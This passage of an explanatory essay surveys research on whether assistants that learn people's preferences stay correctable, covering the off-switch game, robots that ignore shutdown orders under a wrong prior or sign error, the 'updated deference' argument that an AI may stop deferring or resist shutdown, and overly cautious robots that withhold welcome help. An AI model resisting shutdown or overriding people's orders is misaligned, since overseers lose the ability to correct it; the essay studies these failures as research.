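The researchers then recruited 50 real people. Each marked their preferences between some pairs of answers, and later compared personalised answers with others without knowing which were which. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's answers 68.2 per cent of the time, and to answers from a model trained on the same varied answers without personalisation 72.3 per cent of the time. Learning preferences entirely from simulated people therefore helped with real people, though less than with simulated ones. Real people may have had preferences less familiar to the model, or they may have chosen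 less consistently than the simulated people, whose contradictions the researchers had removed.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the individual, since some answers are better for nearly everyone. In the simulated test, a model trained with one of the same preference-learning methods, but apparently without any examples from the user, beat the original model 72.4 per cent of the time. The human study did not include this model as a comparison.

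A simpler task in the same study tested a new combination of familiar preferences. Simulated users wanted film and book reviews that were positive or negative, or concise or wordy. After eight examples, the assistant won 80.4 per cent of comparisons for the kinds of user in its training and 73.6 per cent for "interpolated" users, who seem to be those with a preference on both scales. The loss was modest for these users, who resemble the patient who is particular about both force and speed.

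The study was not designed to find people whose preferences lay clearly outside the simulated population. Singh and colleagues recruited participants evenly across genders and continents to match the traits behind the simulated people. They kept to harmless subjects such as travel and left out questions about values because they were concerned about reinforcing users' biases, though they report that the method also helps on PRISM, a set of real people's preferences that concerns values. When they built the simulated population, they also regenerated the data if users disagreed with each other too much, since some overlap helps the assistant apply what it learned from one person to the next. This again traded coverage for structure, and it may have removed some of the simulated users with the most unusual wishes.

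The format also limits what a person can express. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of people, and a choice is informative only if the answers differ in something the person cares about. Suppose someone who would like to stay at home asks how to spend a free week. If one answer recommends Lisbon and the other Oslo, she has to mark one as better, and the assistant learns which trip she would dislike less.

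## Can the person correct an agent that has misread them?

When an assistant misreads someone, that person's natural remedy is to object. An assistant that is unsure of their wishes should have a reason to listen, since an objection gives it new information. But it has to interpret the objection using the same beliefs about people that led to the mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea in a small game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the person get the same reward, which is U if the robot acts and zero if it ends up off.

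A rational person who knows U allows the action unless U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, while acting at once is worth E[U]. If the action looks worthwhile on average, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0],

which is the probability that the action is bad, multiplied by the average harm it would then do. This can't be negative, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

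Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant still asks in the second case, but it expects to gain only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first.

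### When asking seems pointless

If the range moves up by another ten points, to between 0 and 100, booking and asking are both worth 50, so asking gains nothing. An assistant is in this position if every simulated traveller in its training would have liked the hotel. It gives no probability to Alice hating the hotel, even though she may.

A robot can be very unsure about a person's preferences and still have no reason to ask about them. In the earlier office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Making one of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1 to every simulated person, so the robot is certain that U is 1 even if it knows nothing about θ. Someone who regards both items as clutter would want to stop it, but the robot expects no one to object.

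A robot that is certain an action is good for the person gains nothing by waiting to see whether the person stops it, so any small drawback of waiting makes it act at once. If the action is worth 1 and the robot thinks that people stop a good action by mistake once in a hundred times, waiting is worth only 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is certain of an action's value to the person, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes.

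Slight remaining doubt about what a person wants does little to keep an agent open to correction. In the hotel example with a gain of 0.5, Neth calculates that the assistant stops asking Alice once it expects more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers to be misleading. An answer might mislead because the connection garbles it, or because Alice is deceiving the assistant or herself about what she wants.

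Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. To analyse such cases, they assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term measures the benefit of the person's knowledge, which disappears as the robot becomes certain. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values of U, so this formula does not cover a robot whose training has ruled them out. Hadfield-Menell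 and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

Later studies changed other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, but leaves open how the results depend on the prior. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the robot each have private information, and the best robot sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when asked, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

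The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible agent accepts correction) extends the game to many rounds. A robot told to switch off after its first proposal then has a reason to stay on, because it might have a better proposal for the next round. Letting the person also answer "wait" removes this reason. The post notes that agents that fail in such ways usually pause or act cautiously instead of carrying out the rejected plan. However, those agents have correct beliefs about the range of things people might want. A commenter argues that human irrationality does little harm if the agent models it correctly, and that the serious problems come from a wrong model of the person or a prior that leaves out the person's values.

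### Corrections that wear off

People can also correct an agent through their behaviour. In the tea and coffee example, the agent has seen the woman choose tea 12 times and coffee 8 times, and it favours the tea type by 6,561 to 1. Suppose she notices that it keeps serving her tea in the afternoon and deliberately chooses coffee four times in a row. Each choice divides the odds by 9, so the odds are even after the fourth. A fifth coffee choice would lead the agent to start serving coffee.

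But the agent would also serve coffee in the morning, when she wants tea. Once she returns to her usual habits, her next five choices will typically include three teas and two coffees, making the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the tea type. After 20 choices, the odds are typically back at 6,561 to 1. She can't teach the agent that the time of day matters, only change which part of the day it gets wrong.

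Correcting the agent also becomes harder the longer it has observed her. After 100 observations, tea typically leads by 20 choices, so she would need to choose coffee 20 times in a row to make the odds even, including on some mornings when she would rather have tea. The TALENTS system, which redistributes a little probability after each action, would respond to a correction much faster but also return to its old belief just as fast.

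She would do better if the agent asked before pouring each cup. Suppose she loses one point for each wrong drink. The agent classifies her as the tea type, who wants coffee one time in ten, so it estimates that asking would save her 0.1 points. She actually wants coffee four times in ten, so asking would save her 0.4. If the time and annoyance of each question take away 0.2 points, the agent will not ask, even though asking would leave her 0.2 points better off per cup.

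The LessWrong article *updated deference* describes a more general version of this problem. An AI that is unsure which goal is right may defer to people because they know something it doesn't. But from its point of view, it would do even better to learn what it can by observing them and then act on its own. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it behaves like an AI with a fixed goal and no longer has a reason to defer, even if its prior led it to the wrong goal. An AI that can foresee this may also resist being shut down earlier so that it can act on what it will learn.

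### Orders that look like mistakes

A direct order seems harder to misread than a choice of drink. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot should follow a direct order. In each round, the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. An obedient robot always follows the order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate θ and then takes the best action for that estimate.

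If the robot's model is correct, the best robot that infers the person's preferences does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. Blind obedience is optimal only if the person always gives the best order. For example, a car should let its owner take over in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. As the robot learns more about the person's preferences, it follows fewer bad orders, until it follows only correct ones. The more mistakes a person makes, the more they eventually gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys.

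These results assume that the true θ is among the robot's hypotheses. Milli and colleagues also proved that an inferring robot follows an order only if it is the best action for at least one θ the robot considers. Suppose the office-supplies robot can make two paperclips, two staples, one of each, or nothing. Making nothing is worth 0 to every simulated person, and making one of each is worth 1. When the person who sees both as clutter orders it to make nothing, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake.

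Repeating the order does not help. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values paperclips and staples equally would order nothing by mistake about 11 per cent of the time, because they have no strong favourite, compared with about 8 per cent for someone who values only paperclips. Each repetition makes the robot more confident that the person values both equally, so it keeps making paperclips and staples.

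Milli and colleagues tested less extreme errors in simulations where a person's preferences were a weighted sum of ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether people care about something should therefore include it in the model, although the robot may then take longer to learn.

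How the robot estimates θ also matters. A robot that ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the orders most probable will follow any first order that is best for some θ, as long as it limits how strong a preference it can infer. Its actions also stay the same if it is wrong about how often people make mistakes. A robot that weighs the orders against its prior does best when its model is correct, but it has neither guarantee. Training in simulation pushes an agent towards this second approach, with the simulated population as its prior.

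Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey for a trial period, such as the first ten orders. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and had little downside otherwise.

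Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that other errors can pass this check. Suppose a software fault makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same. It then predicts every order perfectly, so it passes, but afterwards it always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

### Ignoring a shutdown order

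Carey also built a game in which a robot disregards a shutdown order regardless of what it has learned about the person. The person's θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is a gain of 2 if θ is 0 and a loss of 50 if θ is 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ.

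The faulty robot assigns the risky path a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe path or the 0 it would get for shutting down, so nothing the person does can change its decision. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

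Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem as the sign error. Suppose the reward formula is correct but every simulated person had θ = 0. The robot is then certain that the risky path is worth 2. If a real person with θ = 1 orders it to shut down, they will seem to be making a mistake. The robot will continue, and the person will lose 50.

One alternative is to build the robot to always shut down when ordered to, whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe path and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This approach is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the order would reach it, it takes that route and the average becomes negative again.

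Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive through the robot's reward. If the reward for shutting down is large, even robots that work correctly shut down and do nothing useful. If it equals what the robot would have received by continuing, a slight advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the button determines whether the robot accepts shutdown. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify, that works even when the robot's prior and reward are wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a system is possible but does not provide one.

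### When the true goal only seems unlikely

A person may be unable to correct a robot even if it gave their true goal some probability from the start. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, someone who wants both remaining blocks at the side cannot get that shape if the robot's initial probability for it is below one third. The robot always completes the shape with one block at the side and one on top instead.

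This happens because the person's only good move for the first shape is also a good move for the second. More generally, suppose a move is one of k equally good moves for the true goal and one of m for the alternative. If the person makes no mistakes, the robot's belief in the true goal after seeing the move is

m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b)).

In the block example, k = 1 and m = 2, so the belief is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half when b is below one third. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the move. If m were 5, the move would be more informative, because someone with the alternative goal would make it only one time in five, and the threshold for b would fall from one third to one sixth.

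The earlier result about a grain of truth does not help here, because the person gets only one move before the robot finishes the structure. In a longer task, further moves might give the robot enough evidence to correct its mistake. If the designer's simulated people wanted the second shape more than two thirds of the time, a real person who wants the first cannot get it from this robot, even though many simulated people wanted it too.

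### Reading actions as signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to read a person's moves as deliberate signals. It builds on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot. In their version, the robot first models a simpler robot that takes every move literally and sometimes responds with the wrong action. The first robot then works out which move would get a person the best result from the simpler one.

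Suppose b is 0.3, each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one. With moderate randomness (β = 1), the simpler robot would correctly finish the second shape about 54 per cent of the time after a block at the side and about 88 per cent after a block on top. Someone who wants the second shape should therefore start with the top block, so that a block at the side can signal the first shape.

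This reasoning depends on the simpler robot making occasional mistakes. If it never did, it would finish the second shape after either move, and the person would have no reason to prefer the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's guarantee also applies only when every goal has a distinct first move that puts the person at no disadvantage. In other tasks, the person may have to take a detour to signal their goal clearly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* adds that there may be several consistent ways to assign meanings to actions, so the person and the robot could settle on different ones.

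A further objection is that people may not signal at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a signal-reading robot paired with a person who doesn't. The proof starts from a literal robot and a person who doesn't teach. The result can't get worse if the person begins to teach, and it can't improve if the robot begins to look for signals, because a literal robot is already the best response to a person who doesn't teach.

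The study also used recordings of 60 people crossing a grid with three colours of tile, each of which was either harmless or took points away. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route which colours were safe. Even with these participants, the literal robot identified the safe colours at least as accurately as the signal-reading robot. Only 70 per cent of the participants who knew they were being watched fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just crossing the grid. In simulations, the same mix of teachers and non-teachers lowered the signal-reading robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and barely affected the literal robot's, but this did not fully explain the result.

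The block example supports both this objection and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply that reading signals gives people more control. The table shows how many people get the shape they want from robots that start with b = 0.3, depending on how many real people want the first shape.

| Robot and people | 30% want the first shape | 50% want the first shape |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, with or without signals | 70% | 50% |
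| Signal-reading robot, people who signal | 100% | 100% |
| Signal-reading robot, people who do not signal | 65% | 75% |

The literal robot does slightly better when its prior is correct and people don't signal, as Milli and Dragan proved. But it does so by failing everyone who wants the first shape. If more than a third of real people want that shape, the signal-reading robot does better even when nobody signals, because it relies less on the wrong prior. The proof doesn't cover this case, because a literal robot with the wrong prior is no longer the best response to the people it meets.

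Neither robot can help someone who wants a shape not on its list, such as a straight tower with both remaining blocks on top. If the person puts the first of these blocks on top, both robots become certain that the goal is the second shape and add the last block at the side.

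## Can the agent notice the mismatch, and what should it do then?

An agent becomes almost certain that the woman who drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon is the tea type. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that such probabilities only rank hypotheses against each other. To notice its mistake, the agent has to compare its best hypothesis with the data, not just with the other hypotheses.

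### Checking a prediction

The tea type chooses coffee one time in ten, so it would choose about 2 coffees in 20 choices. The woman chose 8. The tea type would choose 8 or more coffees in about one run in 2,400, and the coffee type would choose 12 or more teas in about one run in 17 million. The agent can therefore conclude that neither hypothesis describes her, even though it has no better one.

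Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. As *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes it, one simulates new data from the fitted model, picks a summary T, such as the number of coffees, and asks how often the simulated data are as extreme as the real data:

p = P( T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) ).

The result depends on the choice of T. Suppose the designer had added a type that chooses tea 60 per cent of the time at any hour. This type predicts 8 coffees in 20 choices, which is the number observed, so a check on the total finds nothing wrong. A check on the afternoons alone reveals the mismatch, because all 8 afternoon choices were coffee, and this type would produce 8 coffees in a row only about 7 times in 10,000. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends comparing subgroups like this, especially groupings that the model leaves out, but someone has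 to think of grouping the choices by time of day first. The example also shows that simulating a wider range of people can hide a mismatch from the simplest check.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a way for an agent to test its hypothesis about how a partner behaves, even when the agent's predictions change at every step. The test uses the hypothesis to generate many imaginary sequences of actions, scores them, and rejects the hypothesis if the partner's real sequence scores too differently. They tried it on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of them with a false hypothesis. With partners whose action probabilities varied at random over time, the test's accuracy was usually close to 100 per cent. One score, which compared only the average frequency of each action, was very poor at catching false hypotheses, because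 all these partners had the same averages over a long enough period.

A misfit is not always a problem. The person who chooses tea 75 per cent of the time at any hour will eventually fail any test of the tea type, even though the agent serves them well. With enough data, a test will reject almost any model of a person, and *Bayesian Workflow* says there is no general rule for when a failed check calls for a change.

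An apparently simpler method, adding a "none of the above" hypothesis and applying Bayes' rule, can reveal the mismatch, but this hypothesis also has to assign probabilities to what the person does. If it treats every choice as a coin toss and starts with a probability of 1 per cent, it overtakes the tea type after the woman's 20 choices, with odds of about 7 to 1. The agent can then tell that something is wrong, but it can't use the hypothesis to decide what to serve, because both options are still equally likely under it.

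### A push away from the body

The Boltzmann model already contains a hypothesis of this kind, because it treats people as choosing at random when β is zero. A robot that estimates β instead of fixing it can tell when a person's behaviour makes little sense under any preference it considers. Bobu and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 study of robots that learn from physical corrections.

In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup past a woman, who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot represents her preferences as a weighted sum of features, including the arm's height above the table but not its distance from her. Her push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table. A robot that learns from every push infers that she wants the cup carried lower, so it lowers the rest of its route.

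The new method asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with less effort. The robot therefore calculates u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / ( 2 · ( ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² ) ),

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. In a simplified case with two dimensions, suppose she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 3 downwards. The downward part alone would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 · (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If she had pushed down with a force of 3 and sideways with only 0.5, β̂ would be 4.

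The robot then adjusts its weights by

change in weights = −α · w · (features after the push − features before it),

where the weights measure costs and α is a learning rate. Earlier methods in effect set w to 1. Here, w is roughly the probability that the push concerned something the robot knows about, given β̂. When this probability is low, the robot yields to the push but learns almost nothing from it.

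To find out which values of β̂ to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of a real robot arm's movement: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ with and without that feature in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature. Designers can therefore calibrate such an alarm by leaving known preferences out of the model, without needing to find ones they never thought of.

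In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, the cautious robot's movements ended up significantly closer to the intended ones than those of a robot that learned from every push. There was no significant difference when the model included the feature, so the caution did no measurable harm in those cases.

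Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. But they did not rate the cautious robot significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or for doing the task their way. This is to be expected, since the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person wants.

### When the alarm is wrong

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people demonstrated avoiding the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct preference. When they demonstrated keeping the cup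 away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every preference it considered.

The alarm failed when people started from a different position. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's routes passed close to the laptop, so the robot's confidence stayed low when it learned from all 12 demonstrations together. An assistant that serves one person may not see such varied evidence for a long time.

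The opposite problem also occurred. People who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it to the table at once and keeping it there. Their demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, even though the robot could represent their preference.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a missing preference from a wrong model of human behaviour. In the home-office example, a low β̂ could come from Cleo, who needs the robot to learn a new goal, or from the man looking for his glasses, who only needs it to interpret his behaviour differently.

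### What an agent can do after an alarm

The table applies five possible responses to the tea and coffee example.

| Response | What the agent does | Cost to someone it had understood |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks "tea or coffee?" before each cup | Needless questions |
| Defer | Lets the person make the drink | The help itself |
| Act only where all hypotheses agree | Boils the water and stops there | A half-finished job |
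| Use a safe default | Brings a glass of water | The drink they wanted |
| Add a hypothesis | Considers whether the choice depends on the hour | Time, and the risk of learning a pattern that is only chance |

Whether any of these is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right. Suppose one person in a hundred is like the woman in the example, and everyone else is a tea type or a coffee type. The agent raises an alarm if a person departs from their best-fitting type in at least 7 of 20 choices. Among 10,000 people, it will flag about 74 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 24 of the other 9,900. If the threshold is 5 departures instead, it will flag 95 unfamiliar people, but also almost 430 ordinary ones.

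Under the earlier penalties of 1 point for a wrong drink and 0.2 for a question, asking makes the woman 0.2 points better off per cup. It makes an ordinary tea drinker 0.1 points worse off, because serving tea without asking would have lost only 0.1. Asking everyone who triggers the alarm therefore helps on balance only if more than a third of the alarms are genuine. About three quarters are genuine with a threshold of 7 departures, but fewer than one in five with a threshold of 5. The agent can't work out the best threshold from its training population, because that population contains no unfamiliar people.

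### Asking about the right thing

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies this trade-off for language models. It assumes that a user gains from an answer close to their preferences and loses something each time the assistant asks a question. It also assumes that the assistant knows the true distribution of users' preferences, but an assistant is wrong about that distribution when it faces a person its training didn't cover.

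A vague request for more information may not help much either. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot that learns to carry a cup from demonstrations. If the cup passes a laptop at very different distances across a person's demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The robot can't tell which from behaviour alone, so it looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, names the most likely one, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

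A study with 12 people and a real robot arm compared a request that named the feature with two other requests. One only asked for more demonstrations, and the other first showed what the robot had learned so far. Naming the feature improved the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. The other requests reduced it by 0.018 and 0.016. The effects are small, but they suggest that people often can't work out what a robot has misunderstood just by watching it.

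The robot in this study always named the right feature because the researchers chose it. A robot using this method can ask only about features on a list. In some of the simulations, the researchers shortened the list by asking a language model what a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This spares most people pointless questions, but it could remove a feature that an unusual person cares about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses similar signals to choose which behaviours a person should compare, also starts from a given set of features.

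Two recent studies of language-model assistants also involve hidden preferences that the assistant, or whoever prepared its questions, could reasonably think to ask about. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gives each user one to three hidden preferences about a subject such as travel or personal finance. The assistant asks one question per turn, and the user answers truthfully. Assistants generally succeeded less often and needed more turns as the number of preferences grew. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studies how clarifying questions affect people. GPT-5 wrote 54 possible questions, and the researchers chose 18 that they judged likely to reveal meaningful preferences. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about a user like Cleo, whose wish nobody anticipated.

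People also differ in whether they want to be asked questions at all. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents with simulated users who have different preferences about questions. One wants at least three, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and another dislikes answering any, so the agent loses reward for asking. An agent that has never trained with someone who dislikes questions may ask about one unfamiliar preference and violate another by asking.

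### Handing back control

A robot that shares control with a person can help less when it notices a mismatch. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studied people who steer a robot arm with a keyboard while the robot guesses their goal and helps them reach it. In one test, the arm moved towards a goal that was not on the robot's list. The robot quickly gave one of the listed goals a probability of almost 1, although its confidence that this goal explained the movement stayed low. A robot that shared control according to that probability would have taken over completely and steered the wrong way.

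Their system uses the confidence estimate instead. The person's share of control is

min(1, 1/β̂),

so the robot supplies three quarters of the command when β̂ is 4 and none of it when β̂ is 1 or less.

Eleven people tried the system in simulation. When the goal was on the list, it helped about as much as a standard method that takes more control as the arm approaches the predicted goal. When the task was new, the standard method pulled the arm towards the wrong place, and people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the system than with the standard method. They did about as well as with no assistance, because the system effectively gave them none. People rated the robot poorly on how well it understood and helped them with new tasks until it had learned those tasks.

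Deferring therefore works best for people who can do the job themselves. The patient in the scratching task has a robot because they can't easily reach the itch, so handing back control would leave them without help. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very unsteady operator could look like someone with a new goal. People with impaired movement may then lose assistance because of the same unsteadiness that makes them need it.

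### Caution and safe defaults

The agent can also take only actions that would be acceptable under every plausible preference. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of this for robots whose designers forget something. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well in a training world of dirt and grass, but the real world also contains lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

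A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava. The alternative is to treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and to remember the world for which she wrote it. Any reward that would have led to the same behaviour in training is then equally plausible. Since there was no lava in training, the robot can't rule out that crossing it would be terrible. It draws a set of plausible reward weights w and chooses the route ξ that does best in the worst case:

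ξ\* = argmax over ξ of ( min over w of w · φ(ξ) ),

where φ(ξ) counts the features of the route. In simulated worlds that were 5 per cent lava, this robot entered the lava substantially less often than the literal one. It did so even when it had no sensor for lava and received only raw readings that differed from those for dirt and grass. Its advantage was less reliable when it first had to classify every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target.

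Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. It can't tell a good surprise from a bad one, so an assistant built this way would withhold a lot of help that people would welcome.

Worst-case planning also requires a baseline to compare each outcome with. If the designers give the starting position a value of zero under every reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. That is sensible near lava, but it doesn't help a patient with an itch. In these experiments, the robot did better when it compared outcomes with the average features of its behaviour in training. This baseline assumes that whatever was normal in training is still harmless.

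This kind of caution would help Cleo only if the robot's possible rewards included some value for papers on the floor. The robot could then recognise that training had left this value open, and leave her piles alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If every hypothesis is wrong in the same way, the hypotheses don't conflict, and even the worst case looks fine. For example, an agent that considers only tea and coffee would boil water, because both need it, even for someone who wants a cold drink.

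### Learning a new hypothesis

An agent can give an unfamiliar person what they want only if it adds a new hypothesis about their goal. When Zurek and colleagues' robot detected a new task, it asked for five demonstrations, learned a goal from them and added it to its list of possible goals. People then did better with the robot's help than without it on the harder of two new tasks, pouring from a cup. On the simpler task, moving to a new location, the help let them press fewer keys but did not make them more accurate.

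Five demonstrations are a lot to ask of someone who wanted help, and much of the later work tries to learn more from less input. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a person teaches a missing feature by moving the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to one side. In the paper's own method, the person moves objects while the robot's path stays fixed. If someone slides the laptop away from the path, only the laptop has changed, so there are fewer possible reasons for the correction than when someone pushes the robot.

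A person can give even more direct guidance in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to learn which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much they matter. Cleo could tell the robot that she wants her papers on the floor in date order, which it might never have worked out from watching her.

Even so, a new hypothesis based on one person's recent behaviour may fit a coincidence. If the woman happens to choose coffee on three rainy afternoons, an agent that is free to invent explanations could infer that she drinks it because of the rain. The agent also has to know how to act on what it learns. The robots in these studies can plan for a new goal once they have a formula for it, but a trained network with a fixed policy, like PALM's, may have no suitable behaviour.

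### People no test can detect

All these responses require the agent to notice the mismatch, and with some people it will not. Suppose a woman chooses tea on nine mornings out of ten and always drinks coffee in the afternoon, but the agent has seen her only in the morning. Her choices so far have exactly the same probabilities as those of the tea type, so any test will flag her exactly as often as it flags the tea type, no matter how many mornings the agent observes.

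Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran into this limit in their experiments. Some of their simulated partners followed decision trees, in which each action depended on what the agent had done before. The agent's behaviour often explored only part of the tree, so the test could not reject a hypothesis that was wrong only about the rest. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of each tree and caught many more false hypotheses, especially for this kind of partner.

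Experiments of this sort do little harm in a game. An assistant could offer a client coffee one morning to see what happens, but it shouldn't throw away her letters to find out whether she wanted to keep them. Suppose it has watched her file bills and receipts just as Ada would, and then comes across letters from her late husband. If it threw them away because Ada would have, the client's objection would be strong evidence that she differs from Ada, but the letters would already be gone.

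The agent could ask the woman in advance about situations in which it hasn't seen her act. It could also be careful whenever a situation is new, as the robot was with lava. But the letters may not look new to it. If the simulated clients also had old letters, and all of them wanted the letters thrown away, the robot will have handled this situation thousands of times in training. Neither the woman's past behaviour nor the letters themselves would then give it any reason to stop.
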